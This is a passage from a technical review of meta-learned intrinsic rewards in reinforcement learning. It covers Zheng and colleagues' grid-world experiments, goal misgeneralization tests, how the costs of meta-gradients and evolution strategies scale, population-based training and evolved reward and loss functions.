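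The baseline agents learned from the extrinsic reward and aimed to maximise the return of either each episode or the whole lifetime. Some also received an exploration bonus. A count-based bonus is larger for states the agent has visited less often, and a curiosity bonus called ICM is larger when the agent's own model predicts an outcome badly. None of the baselines carried anything over from one lifetime to the next, whereas the learned reward was trained on roughly 256 million steps of other agents' experience in Random ABC and four times as many in Key-Box. Its lead over the baselines therefore measures how useful that stored knowledge was, but doesn't show that training a reward function is the best use of that much experience.

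### Exploration that stops

In Empty Rooms, the agent starts every episode in the middle of the top-left room of four. Reaching the invisible goal square gives a positive reward and ends the episode. New agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the extrinsic reward, with or without the count-based bonus.

Zheng and colleagues also plotted the rewards during the first 3,000 steps of some lifetimes. The learned reward favoured unvisited squares until the agent found the goal. After that, it favoured returning to the goal and no longer rewarded exploration. The count-based and curiosity bonuses also encouraged the search, but they kept rewarding exploration after the agent had found the goal, which interfered with returning to it.

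In Random ABC, agents with the learned reward came close to the hand-written strategy of trying A, then C, then keeping to the better one. In Zheng and colleagues' example lifetime, A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The intrinsic reward favoured A in the first episode, whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried in the second, and A in the third, regardless of the order in which the agent had tried them. Trips to B earned a negative intrinsic reward throughout.

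The example doesn't show how finely the reward function weighs what the agent finds. A is worth only 0.2, so the agent should try C next, and the example doesn't include a case where A is valuable enough to make the trip to C pointless.

### A key worth nothing in itself

Key-Box has three boxes with the same range of values as the objects in Random ABC, but the agent has to pick up a key, which gives no extrinsic reward, before it can open any of them. Although this rule is simple, the task has more than 3 billion possible states because the agent, the key and the boxes all start each episode in new places. That is about the number of ways to put five things on different squares of a 9 × 9 grid.

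Agents trained on the extrinsic reward did not learn to open any box, while agents with the learned reward explored almost optimally. One likely reason is that a new agent that opens the three boxes equally often earns nothing on average. In half of all lifetimes it loses reward, and it then learns from the extrinsic reward to avoid the boxes.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the reward function captured the need for the key. They infer this from the agents' success; they plot the rewards for the other three worlds but not for this one. Rewarding the agent for opening boxes in the early episodes, regardless of their contents, might have worked too, because the agent's own value estimates would have passed some of that reward back to the key. The agents' success shows that the reward function led them through a step that earns no task reward, but not exactly which events it rewarded.

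### Loosening a policy before the rewards swap

In Non-stationary ABC, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1 at first, and they swap values three times during a lifetime. B is always worth −0.5. Agents with the learned reward recovered from a swap more quickly than the baselines.

In the lifetime that Zheng and colleagues plotted, the intrinsic reward for the agent's usual choice turned negative a few episodes before the swap at episode 500. This raised the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, so the agent was already less committed to its usual object when that object lost its value.

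This helps because policy-gradient updates are small when an agent almost always picks the same action. In the two-action example used earlier for LIRPG, an update changes θ in proportion to π(a1)π(a2), the product of the two probabilities. The product is 0.0099 for an agent that picks one action 99 per cent of the time and 0.16 for one that picks it 80 per cent of the time, so the second agent's policy changes about sixteen times as fast. Loosening the policy reduces reward in the last few episodes before the swap but increases it by more afterwards.

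The swaps come at regular intervals, so a network that counts episodes can predict them. Zheng and colleagues did not test swaps at irregular times, when a reward function could only react to each change or keep the policy slightly random all the time.

### What happens without history or the lifetime return

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Zheng and colleagues trained some reward functions that received only the current time step, without the agent's history. They also trained some to increase single-episode return instead of lifetime return.

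The history was crucial for good performance, as one would expect in worlds that all require information about the past.

The lifetime return helped in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box, where trying an uncertain object can mean a loss in that episode. Empty Rooms is not among them, probably because exploring there carries no such risk. A failed search gets the same zero reward as staying put, and a successful one is rewarded in the same episode.

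### Knowing what to do and knowing how to do it

RL² and MAML make a fairer comparison because they also learned from many lifetimes before the test. RL² is a recurrent policy that acts over a whole lifetime. MAML learns starting weights for a policy so that a few updates adapt it to a new task.

RL² did better than the learned reward, though agents with the learned reward eventually reached about the same level as RL² and outperformed MAML. Both RL² and MAML performed well from the start of a lifetime because their policies could already move around the grid and reach objects, while agents with the learned reward started from random policies.

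Zheng and colleagues distinguish between knowing how to act and knowing what to aim for. A policy contains knowledge of how to act, which affects behaviour immediately, while a reward function contains knowledge of what to aim for, which affects behaviour only after the agent has learned from it. The researchers expected rewards to be more useful when the agent's actions or learning algorithm change, and they tested this in Random ABC. They did not claim that rewards are a better place to store knowledge in general.

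The first test reversed the meaning of the actions, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. New agents still learned well from the reward, but RL² and MAML did poorly because their policies relied on the old meanings. This is a fairly easy test for a reward function. An agent that starts with a random policy hasn't learned what its actions do, so relabelling them hardly changes its problem as long as the reward depends on where the agent goes. The result is also little evidence of how RL² would have done if its training had included reversed actions.

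The next experiment added four diagonal moves. The learned reward also helped agents that had these extra actions, although it had been trained without them. The policies from RL² and MAML could not be used, since they had no way of choosing an action that did not exist during training.

In the most interesting test, Zheng and colleagues changed the learning algorithm. They had trained the reward function with actor-critic agents, which adjust a policy directly with the help of a value estimate, but it also helped Q-learners. The theory of optimal rewards does not guarantee this, because the best reward depends on the learner. Dabney and Barto's SARSA agent had given an earlier hint of it by doing well with a Boxes reward found for a Q-learner, but going from actor-critic to Q-learning is a larger change.

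Zheng and colleagues use "what" more broadly than Sutton and Barto do in their textbook advice. By the textbook standard, a reward for picking up a key is about "how" to succeed, since the designer only cares about the boxes. Zheng and colleagues count it as "what" because it gives the agent something to reach and leaves the agent to work out the moves.

The negative rewards before a swap do not fit either description very well. They make up for how slowly a policy gradient learner changes once it has settled on one choice, so they partly encode knowledge about the learner. They don't direct the agent to anything worth having. Q-learners settle on a choice differently, so this reward function may well transfer to them less easily than the one from Random ABC. Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

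### The same items in evolved and searched rewards

The two kinds of reward are most alike in how they treat useful intermediate acts. Exhaustive search produced a reward for opening a box and a penalty for thirst, although neither changes fitness directly. Key-Box has the same structure, with a key in place of the opened box. The main advance is that the network in Key-Box had to infer the relevant features from the grid, including which object was the key and whether the agent had it, whereas the reward functions for Boxes and Hungry-Thirsty received "half-open" or "thirsty" as ready-made inputs.

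Both lines of work also produced exploration, but of different kinds. The foraging agent's bonus for neglected actions lasted its whole life, which suited a world where the food kept moving. In Empty Rooms, the same bonus would have kept leading the agent away from the goal, as did the count-based bonus that Zheng and colleagues tested. Their learned reward could switch from encouraging exploration to encouraging a return to the goal because its network also received the extrinsic rewards the agent had earned.

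The clearest difference is memory of earlier episodes. In the searches of Singh and colleagues, the reward function encoded only what all environments had in common, and the agent's value function had to capture the rest. In a recurrent reward function, the parameters η hold what is common to all lifetimes, such as the existence of a single goal, and the internal state can hold some facts about the current lifetime, such as the goal's location. Niekum's evolved programs used only the agent's present condition and position and had no such state.

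Some of the rewards found by search helped agents cope with change, as in the step condition of Boxes and the non-stationary tests of Niekum and colleagues, but these reward functions did not take time or history as input. The Boxes reward for opening a box was the same at step 100 as at step 9,900, and it worked because opening boxes was good preparation at any time. In Non-stationary ABC, the same choice has to receive a high reward in one episode and a negative one a little later, which is impossible with a table that assigns each state a fixed reward.

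Zheng and colleagues write that the exhaustive search of 2009 found only simple reward functions, such as preferences for certain objects, and attribute this to the search's inefficiency. This is roughly fair to the 2009 paper, although a thirst penalty concerns the agent's own condition rather than an object.

In the fuller 2010 paper, the best foraging reward depended on the agent's history and was not a preference for any object. Agents with this reward ate nearly seven times as many worms as agents that moved at random, so the reward produced a systematic search and not just more movement.

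Two differences between the experiments support a narrower version of the claim. The foraging search only had to weight a hand-made counter, but Empty Rooms supplied no counter, so training had to produce something that did the same job. The foraging agent's life also had no episodes, so that experiment could not show exploration across episodes.

### Memory or gradients?

Unlike most rewards found by search, the rewards learned in 2020 were trained by meta-gradient and had access to the agent's history through a recurrent network. Either difference could explain why they encoded more.

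The test without history shows that the meta-gradient was not enough by itself. A reward function whose only input is the current time step cannot give a square a high reward before the agent visits it and a low one after a fruitless visit, whichever method sets its parameters. Better optimisation would not have given the Boxes or Hungry-Thirsty rewards this ability, because they needed different inputs.

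The opposite test keeps the history and removes the meta-gradient. Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) came close to this in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*. Their reward function is also a recurrent network with access to the whole lifetime, but they treat it as an agent whose actions are the rewards. They train it with PPO to increase the lifetime return of the agents that learn from it. The outer loop therefore still uses an ordinary policy gradient, but the method never differentiates through the learner's updates.

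Pappalardo and colleagues tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, with new positions at test time. After only 4,000 steps of training, agents with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents with a hand-designed reward that gave frequent feedback. During testing, the reward network received only a sparse signal of success or failure. The researchers used three seeds for the learned rewards, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Still, the experiment shows that a reward function with memory can be useful without a meta-gradient.

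They call the 2020 method the closest to their own but do not include it in their experiments. They expect a meta-gradient to give a less noisy signal but require more computation per update. A direct test would train the same recurrent network both ways in the same grid worlds.

Zheng and colleagues needed an efficient way to set many parameters in any case. The recurrent layer in their network has 64 units and takes 64 inputs, so it alone has about 33,000 parameters, too many for exhaustive search to try even two values for each.

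### If the key stopped being useful

Rewarding an intermediate act helps as long as the act leads to something. Zheng and colleagues did not test what their agents do when the key no longer opens boxes, or when the boxes open without it. The 2009 and 2010 searches included no such test either.

The step condition of Boxes comes closest, since its reward function favoured opening boxes even while they were empty. That was useful because food came later. If the food had come first and then disappeared for good, the same reward function would have kept favouring opening boxes after there was no longer any point.

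Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on policies in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes with keys and chests, where agents earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them took time.

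Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They connect it to Singh and colleagues' argument that a limited agent often earns more true reward when trained on a substitute reward. A substitute that is easier to learn from can work well during training, then stop matching the real goal when conditions change.

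*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar effect in a grid world where agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. When tested in 200-step episodes, agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem, because those agents sometimes experienced a world without monsters.

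These experiments tested policies trained on the correct reward, so they do not show what would happen with a learned reward function. A mistake in a learned reward could be harder to correct. An agent that overvalues keys can unlearn this if it keeps training on the extrinsic reward. The agents of Zheng and colleagues learn only from the intrinsic reward, so if that reward still favoured the key, further training would strengthen the mistake, and every new agent would learn it too.

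On the other hand, their reward function receives the history of extrinsic rewards and could in principle respond when the key stops leading to reward. It learned to do something like this for objects A and C, whose values varied during training. But the key was necessary in every Key-Box lifetime, so the reward function was never trained on cases where it wasn't. Varying the training might help. In another game tested by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained with a coin always at the end of the level ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The equivalent in Key-Box would be to include some lifetimes in which the boxes open without a key.

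Reward functions can also drop an outdated value if they continue to change. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures that inherit from their mothers the weights of their reward function and an expectation of how much reward each part should bring. The mothers adjust both according to their own experience before passing them on. The population gave up a behaviour that its initial reward function favoured but turned out to be harmful. The simulation had no explicit fitness score. Its reward weights changed from one generation to the next, whereas Zheng and colleagues kept η fixed when they evaluated a finished reward function.

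A later version of the keys-and-chests maze would allow a direct test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the true reward, given only for chests, with a substitute given for keys as well. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two rewards lead to nearly the same behaviour. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that maximises the substitute usually makes long detours for keys it does not need. Researchers could train a reward function on mazes with few keys, freeze it, and count the detours that new agents learn to make in mazes with many keys.

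## How the cost of gradients and of evolution grows with the problem

Whether a meta-gradient or a search that uses only scores is more efficient depends on how many parameters the reward function and the policy have, how many policy updates there are in a lifetime, and how many machines are available. The table compares the meta-gradient with *evolution strategies* (ES), a method that tries many randomly changed copies of the reward function and moves the function's parameters towards those of the copies that scored well.

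| What grows | Meta-gradient | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward parameters | One backward pass still gives every derivative | Noise grows in proportion |
| Policy updates per lifetime | Memory or recalculation grows, and derivatives can explode; truncation limits both but adds bias | Simulation grows in proportion, memory stays the same |
| Policy parameters | Every stored update takes more memory | Only the latest policy of each agent takes more memory |
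| Parallel machines | Average over more lifetimes, but exchange whole gradients | Average over more lifetimes and exchange only scores |

### Storing a lifetime of updates

To differentiate through a policy update, a program needs the numbers it calculated during that update, such as the outputs of each network layer. It works back from the last update to the first, so it has to keep these numbers for every update until it gets there. Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, put the memory for T updates at roughly

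T × (|A| + |θ| + |v|)

where |A| is the size of one update's intermediate results, |θ| is the size of the policy and |v| is the size of the optimiser's own state, such as its running averages of past gradients.

*Checkpointing* saves memory by calculating some values twice. If the program keeps only the policy and optimiser state from the start of each update and recalculates the rest when needed, memory falls to |A| + T × (|θ| + |v|). If it keeps only some of these saved states and reruns the updates between them, memory grows with the square root of the number of steps (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021, *Gradients are Not All You Need*).

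The program can also work forwards and keep a running record of how each reward parameter has affected each policy parameter. This record doesn't grow with the lifetime, but its size is |η| × |θ|. That is manageable for the two numbers that Xu and colleagues learned, but not for a large reward network.

### Derivatives that explode

Even with unlimited memory, the exact derivative can be useless. For a policy with a single parameter θ and the update θ′ = θ + αJ′(θ), each update multiplies a small difference in θ by 1 + αJ″(θ), where J″ is the curvature of the return that the agent is maximising. If this factor is 1.01 at every update, the difference grows by 5 per cent over 5 updates and by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹ over 5,000. If the factor is 0.99, the difference shrinks almost to zero over 5,000 updates.

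With many parameters, each factor is a matrix, and the derivative contains long products of these matrices. Metz and colleagues trace the explosions to the matrices' eigenvalues, which measure how much a matrix stretches differences in certain directions. If the largest eigenvalue is typically above 1 in size, the product can grow exponentially.

Metz and colleagues demonstrated this with a *learned optimiser*, a small network that calculates the updates for another network. It trained a digit classifier on a fixed batch of data, so the training involved no randomness. After a few updates, the classifier's loss changed smoothly with the optimiser's parameters, but after many, the curve was jagged in places. The variance of the meta-gradient grew modestly with the number of updates for some parameter values and exponentially for others. They chose this case from ten candidates to show the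 problem clearly. Many random directions through the parameter space gave smooth curves, so a long lifetime can make the meta-gradient explode but doesn't always.

In another test, they tried to train a simulated walking robot by differentiating through 400 steps of its physics, but never got a useful policy despite an extensive search over settings. Truncating the gradient worked, but only at a narrow range of lengths. PPO, which doesn't differentiate through the physics, easily outperformed all of these attempts.

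### What a short window gets wrong

Truncation limits the number of factors, but it also cuts off the reward's later effects. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, named this problem *short-horizon bias* and studied it in learning-rate tuning. Small steps quickly reduce the noise in a network's parameters, while larger steps make more progress in the long run, so an outer loop with a short horizon selects small steps. With a horizon of 100 updates, it set learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

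Vuorio and colleagues measured the bias for reinforcement learning agents on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown average rewards. The outer loop learned two learning rates, one for early in the agent's lifetime and one for late. With only two meta-parameters, they could calculate the true meta-gradient precisely by changing each one slightly. The bias generally fell as the window grew, but a somewhat longer window could be more biased than a shorter one.

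### Noise from sampled experience

An agent learns from the actions it happens to sample, so the meta-gradient varies from one lifetime to the next. Reducing the meta-gradient's bias can greatly increase this variance. On the bandits, the learning rates converged to a local optimum when the meta-gradient included the sampling correction, which credits an early policy for what later policies learn from its experience. Leaving the correction out moved the learning rates away from that optimum, even without truncation.

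The correction includes the probability of every action in every earlier batch. Larger inner-loop batches therefore make the correction noisier, although they normally make a policy gradient less noisy. With the full correction and no truncation, the variance was several orders of magnitude higher than with a one-update window and no correction. Part of this gap arises because the one-update gradient was about ten times too small.

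Some earlier methods tried to correct a different part of the meta-gradient, the second derivatives of the agent's return. They estimated the second derivatives of the *expected* return, averaged over all the experience the agent might have had. But an agent updates from one particular batch, and ordinary differentiation of that update already gives the right answer. Vuorio and colleagues showed that using the expected version adds bias and can add variance.

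*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) analyses agents that do follow the expected policy gradient. Its upper bound on the bias after K updates contains the factor

(1 + αc₂ + Δ)ᴷ⁻¹

where α is the inner step size, c₂ is a constant from the paper's assumptions and Δ is the largest bias in the estimated second derivatives. The bound therefore grows exponentially with K, much like the repeated factor of 1.01. It limits how large the bias can be, and the actual bias may be far smaller.

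### Estimating a gradient from scores alone

ES treats the whole lifetime as a function F(η), which takes the reward parameters and returns a score, such as the lifetime return. It draws n random vectors εᵢ, with one normally distributed number for each reward parameter, and trains one agent on each changed reward function η + σεᵢ. It then calculates

g = (1/nσ) Σ F(η + σεᵢ) εᵢ

where σ sets the size of the changes. The formula weights each vector by its score, so g tends to point towards changes that went with high scores. On average, g is the gradient of a blurred version of F, in which each point takes the average score of the reward functions around it.

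The inner loop doesn't need to be differentiable, because the formula uses only its final score. ES could therefore tune the reward of an ordinary Q-learner. Each agent needs memory only for its current state, however long its lifetime is.

The lifetimes are also independent, so each can run on its own machine. If the machines share their random seeds, they can recreate each other's vectors and need to exchange only scores. A single graphics processor can also run many agents at once. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that this works because all the changed networks have the same structure. Evolved programs such as Niekum's each perform a different sequence of operations, so they are much harder to run side by side.

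Blurring also helps with jagged objectives. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with a wide bowl, (x/10)², plus a ripple, 0.1 sin(wx/π). Raising w makes the ripple steeper but no taller. When w is large, the derivative at a single point mostly measures the ripple, and an average of such derivatives gets noisier as w rises. ES compares only heights, so its noise stays about the same.

### Why more parameters mean more noise

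The formula multiplies each random vector by the agent's whole score, most of which may be unrelated to the change and so adds noise. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) reduces this noise by testing changes in opposite pairs, η + σε and η − σε, and using only the difference between the two scores.

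Suppose F is approximately linear near η, with gradient G. One pair gives the estimate (G·ε)ε, which equals G on average. For P reward parameters, its total variance is (P + 1)|G|², because the pair measures the slope in only one random direction and the estimate spreads the result over all P parameters. Averaging m pairs divides the variance by m, so the number of lifetimes needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to P.

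Randomness in the lifetimes adds more noise, which also grows with P. A larger σ reduces this noise but blurs F more. However, ES can make progress with a poor estimate if it takes small steps, and errors in parameters that barely affect the score do little harm. The number of parameters can therefore overstate how difficult the search is.

ES can be less noisy than a meta-gradient when there are few meta-parameters and lifetimes are long. In the bandit experiments of Vuorio and colleagues, ES had lower variance than the untruncated, fully corrected meta-gradient, and its variance grew more slowly as lifetimes got longer.

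The next comparison of the methods used a grid world where two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps. The outer loop trained a small network that set how strongly to encourage the agent to vary its choices. ES learned quickly but then drifted away from the good solution it had found. With meta-gradients, the quality of the final result depended largely on the window length. The sampling correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones.

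Vuorio and colleagues, who had limited resources for tuning, concluded that none of the methods was good enough for complex sets of meta-parameters. This seems too strong for intrinsic rewards, since Zheng and colleagues had already trained a recurrent reward network with truncated meta-gradients. But they did so in small grid worlds and relied on the lifetime value function.

### Partial lifetimes without truncation bias

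ES over whole lifetimes updates the reward function only once per batch of complete lifetimes. Truncated ES is faster because it tests each change over a short window, but it has the same kind of short-horizon bias as a truncated meta-gradient. Every changed copy of the reward function starts the window with the same learner, so the scores don't measure how the learner would differ at that point if the reward function had been changed earlier.

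*Persistent evolution strategies* (PES), the method of Vicol and colleagues, removes this bias. It runs n lifetimes side by side, and each keeps its own learner from one window to the next. For every window it does the following:

1. Draw a new random vector εᵢ for each lifetime and add it to that lifetime's running sum ξᵢ.
2. Continue each lifetime for K policy updates with the reward parameters η + σεᵢ, and record the return Fᵢ from this window alone.
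3. Change η in the direction g = (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢ ξᵢ.

The only change to the formula is that ξᵢ replaces εᵢ. Suppose a lifetime has three windows and the reward function has one parameter. Raising the parameter by 1 during the first window subtracts 0.1 in that window, because the agent spends time learning to open an empty box, and adds 1 in the third window, when the box contains food. The change has no other effects, so the true slope is 0.9.

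Truncated ES finds a slope of −0.1 in the first window and zero in the other two, so it lowers the parameter. In the third window, PES multiplies the return by ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃. The return depends on ε₁, so the ε₁ term contributes a slope of 1 on average, which brings the total to 0.9. The terms with ε₂ and ε₃ average to zero but add noise.

How much noise accumulates depends on how the windows affect one another. In the cases that Vicol and colleagues analysed, the variance at one extreme fell in proportion to the number of windows, and at the other it rose at least in proportion to that number. They also measured the variance on a small recurrent network that read 10,000 characters of text. As they divided the text into more windows, the variance fell at first and then rose roughly linearly.

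For differentiable problems, adding an ordinary gradient through the latest window reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. This hybrid no longer works for learners that have no derivative.

PES is unbiased for the blurred objective only while η stays fixed. In practice η changes after every window, so a learner partway through its lifetime still carries the effects of older values. Small outer steps limit this bias but slow training.

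In the test most relevant to long lifetimes, Vicol and colleagues trained a digit classifier for 5,000 updates. The outer loop tuned two numbers that set the learning rate over time, using windows of 10 or 100 updates. Truncated ES settled in a poor region with both window lengths, while PES found the right region. PES also trained a learned optimiser better than truncated ES did, with windows of 4 updates in runs of 1,000. When tuning 29 settings of a classifier, PES beat both truncated ES and random search for the same amount of computation. Vicol and colleagues did not try PES on a reward function.

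### A reward network with 100,000 parameters

The costs are easier to compare in one example. Take a lifetime of 5,000 policy updates and a reward network with 100,000 parameters. This is close to the Key-Box network of Zheng and colleagues, whose layer sizes imply between 84,000 and 117,000 parameters if the grid is 9 × 9. The example also assumes that:

- the policy has 100,000 parameters, and its optimiser, Adam, keeps two more numbers for each of them, so one saved state of the learner takes 1.2 megabytes (MB) at 4 bytes per number;
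- the intermediate results of one update take 5 MB;
- each update uses 16 steps of experience, as in Key-Box;
- the outer loop runs 64 lifetimes at a time.

| Method | Memory per lifetime | Policy updates per change to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full meta-gradient, everything stored | 31 GB | 320,000 |
| Full meta-gradient, checkpoint at every update | 6 GB | 640,000, including reruns |
| Full meta-gradient, checkpoint at every 71st update | 0.5 GB | 640,000, including reruns |
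| Meta-gradient truncated to 5 updates | 31 MB | 320 |
| ES over whole lifetimes | At most 6.2 MB | 320,000 |
| PES with windows of 5 updates | At most 6.6 MB | 320 |

With a checkpoint at every 71st update, the full meta-gradient over all 64 lifetimes would need about 34 GB of memory, which fits on one modern graphics processor. The greater obstacles are that the reward would change only once per lifetime and that the derivative would have to pass through 5,000 updates without exploding. Memory would also become a problem with a larger policy. With 100 million policy parameters, each checkpoint would take 1.2 GB, and keeping all 5,000 would take 6,000 GB.

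The forward method is impractical even for the small policy. Its record would hold 30 billion numbers, or 120 GB for each lifetime.

ES needs little memory, but 64 lifetimes give only 32 pairs. By the straight-line calculation, the variance of its estimate would be about 3,100 times the squared length of the gradient. Reducing the variance to that squared length would take about 100,000 pairs, or 16 billion steps of experience, for a single change to the reward. Zheng and colleagues used about 1 billion steps for their entire training on Key-Box. But their meta-gradients were also noisy, and biased by truncation, so ES might not need 16 billion steps for every useful change.

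With a billion steps each, ES could change the reward function about 200 times, using 64 whole lifetimes each time, while the truncated meta-gradient and PES could each change it 200,000 times. PES would avoid the truncation bias, but noise could accumulate over the 1,000 windows in each lifetime.

Extra machines let ES average over more lifetimes, but they can't shorten a lifetime, because each policy update depends on the one before. If an update and its 16 steps take 10 milliseconds, a lifetime takes 50 seconds. ES would then take about 116 days to make 200,000 changes to the reward, regardless of the number of machines. The truncated meta-gradient would take a little under 3 hours to make as many changes, or about 8 hours if differentiation triples the time.

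### Measured savings in 2025

Kemaev and colleagues reduced the memory needed to store intermediate results. A meta-gradient requires the derivative of a calculation that already contains a gradient. Standard software runs backwards through both levels and stores the intermediate results of both. The second derivatives form a symmetric matrix, so the software can get the same answer by running forwards through the inner gradient calculation, which doesn't require storing its intermediate results. The resulting algorithm, MixFlow-MG, introduces no further approximation.

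They tested it on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters, in three tasks where the system learned a separate learning rate for each parameter, a model's starting weights, or how much each piece of training data should count. It reduced the memory for intermediate results by roughly 75 per cent in about 80 per cent of the configurations, and by more than 90 per cent in some. The time per outer update fell by a median of 12 per cent and a maximum of 25 per cent.

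These tests used windows of only 2, 4 or 8 inner updates. The method does not shrink the checkpoints, which take up more memory as the window gets longer. In the example with 5,000 updates and a checkpoint at each one, it would reduce the 5 MB of intermediate results but leave the 6 GB of checkpoints. It is therefore most useful for computing meta-gradients over short windows in very large models. It does not prevent exploding derivatives or reduce sampling noise, and Kemaev and colleagues did not test it on reinforcement learning.

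Goldie and colleagues recently compared what the two methods require in reinforcement learning, though for learned update rules instead of rewards. They used a meta-gradient for a rule with about 200,000 parameters and ES for learned optimisers with about 1,000. This difference in size fits the way the two methods scale, but the researchers chose each method mostly by following earlier work and did not train the same rule both ways. They rate training as slow with both methods and say both need a lot of experience. Because of these demands, they trained each rule with only one random seed, so their results do not show how much either method varies from run to run.

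## Search without meta-gradients after 2018

A meta-gradient requires a learner whose updates have useful derivatives, a reward function with continuous parameters, and an explicit objective. Searches that use only scores do not need the first two, and simulated evolution can work even without the third. Researchers therefore kept using these searches, though often to find something other than an intrinsic reward. Some looked for a *loss function*, the quantity whose gradient the agent follows when it updates its policy, and others for a complete learning algorithm. Results for one kind of object may not hold for another, because a reward works through the agent's existing learning rule, while a loss replaces part of that rule.

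### Reward weights that change during training

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents saw only the screen and their own game points. Agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because the result at the end was their only feedback on 4,500 actions.

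The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag. Each agent converted these points into its reward using a table of 13 numbers, one for each possible point value. This table is an intrinsic reward function, and the extrinsic reward is the team's win or loss.

The outer loop was *population-based training*. Thirty agents learned at the same time, playing with and against one another. The system periodically compared each agent's rating from training games with another agent's. An agent that had fallen behind copied the better agent's policy, reward table and learning settings. Each copied number then had a 5 per cent chance of going up or down by 20 per cent, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

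This search was very small compared with training a reward network. A copy changed fewer than one of the 13 rewards on average. Because each change multiplied a reward by 0.8 or 1.2, doubling a reward took four increases, and a reward could never become a penalty. But the search added little computation, because training already required a population of agents to serve as one another's opponents and teammates. It could also tune settings that have no derivative, such as a whole number that controlled how often part of the agent's memory updated.

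The rewards changed as the agents improved. Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Agents also defended their base more often towards the end of training. As with LIRPG, the final rewards might not suit an untrained agent.

The trained agents won more often than strong human players. On maps that were new to both, a pair of agents captured 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. Agents that learned by self-play from the game's standard points levelled off below strong human players. The evolved rewards explain only part of this gap, because the better agents also had a varied population to play against and a new kind of memory network. Jaderberg and colleagues list greediness as a weakness of population-based training. It selects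 agents by how well they play now, so it can discard a reward that would have led to better play later, as a truncated meta-gradient can.

### Rewards selected by birth and death

Jaderberg's agents still had a stated goal, to win. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, left the outer objective out altogether. Their agents live in a flat, walled world, gain energy by eating and lose it by moving and simply by staying alive. Agents with more energy are more likely to have offspring and less likely to die, and the risk of death also rises with age. A child gets 40 per cent of its parent's energy, an untrained policy and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function:

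r = w_food · n + 0.01 · w_act · |a|

Here n is the amount of food the agent has just eaten and |a| is how hard it is pushing itself. The two weights define an intrinsic reward and stay fixed for life while the agent learns with PPO. All weights started near zero. Each run lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor.

The weight for food became positive in all five runs and mostly ended above 4. The weight for movement became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in three. A small penalty makes sense because moving costs energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a positive weight helps newborn agents by getting them to explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy once they can forage.

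The agents' short lives fit this explanation. Agents lived for 6,310 steps on average and updated their policies every 1,024 steps, so they made only about six updates. As in Fish-or-Bait, a reward may suit agents with such short lives even if it would be wrong for an experienced agent.

Chance could also explain the split. When Kanagawa and Doya let the weights mutate without selection, the weights eventually spread to the extremes, with every combination of signs. If each sign were random, all five runs would end with positive food weights only once in 32 times, but two positive and three negative movement weights would be about what we'd expect. The negative weights stayed small, though, which is harder to explain by chance.

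The evolved rewards also depended on the environment. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. When food was dense or always in the centre, the rewards hardly evolved, probably because agents could eat enough under almost any reward.

In two further experiments, some of the food was poor or poisonous and had its own reward weight. Poor food gave a fifth of the usual energy, and its weight ranged from negative to positive. Poisonous food reduced the agent's energy, yet its weight was positive in most runs. The agents survived because their reward for normal food was higher still. Natural selection of this kind seems to correct only the parts of a reward that matter most for survival. A meta-gradient would in principle correct the weight for poison however small the harm, although sampling noise can obscure small effects there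 too.

### A loss function for long lifetimes

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen et al., 2018) used evolution strategies to find a loss function instead of a reward. The loss is a small neural network with parameters φ. Its inputs are the agent's recent states and actions and the probabilities that the agent's policy gives to each action. The agent changes its policy to lower the network's output, and the outer loop adjusts φ to increase the return of the agent's policy at the end of its lifetime.

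Houthooft and colleagues argued that gradient-based methods could not optimize the loss parameters φ directly, because the final return is not an explicit function of them. Zheng and colleagues later partly avoided a similar difficulty by truncating the gradient and estimating the return over the rest of the lifetime. Evolution strategies needed neither step. They evaluated each version of the loss by its full effect on the policy over a lifetime of up to 512 rounds of policy updates and 65,536 steps. To get evolution started, Houthooft and colleagues added an ordinary policy gradient loss and phased it out over the first 500 outer updates.

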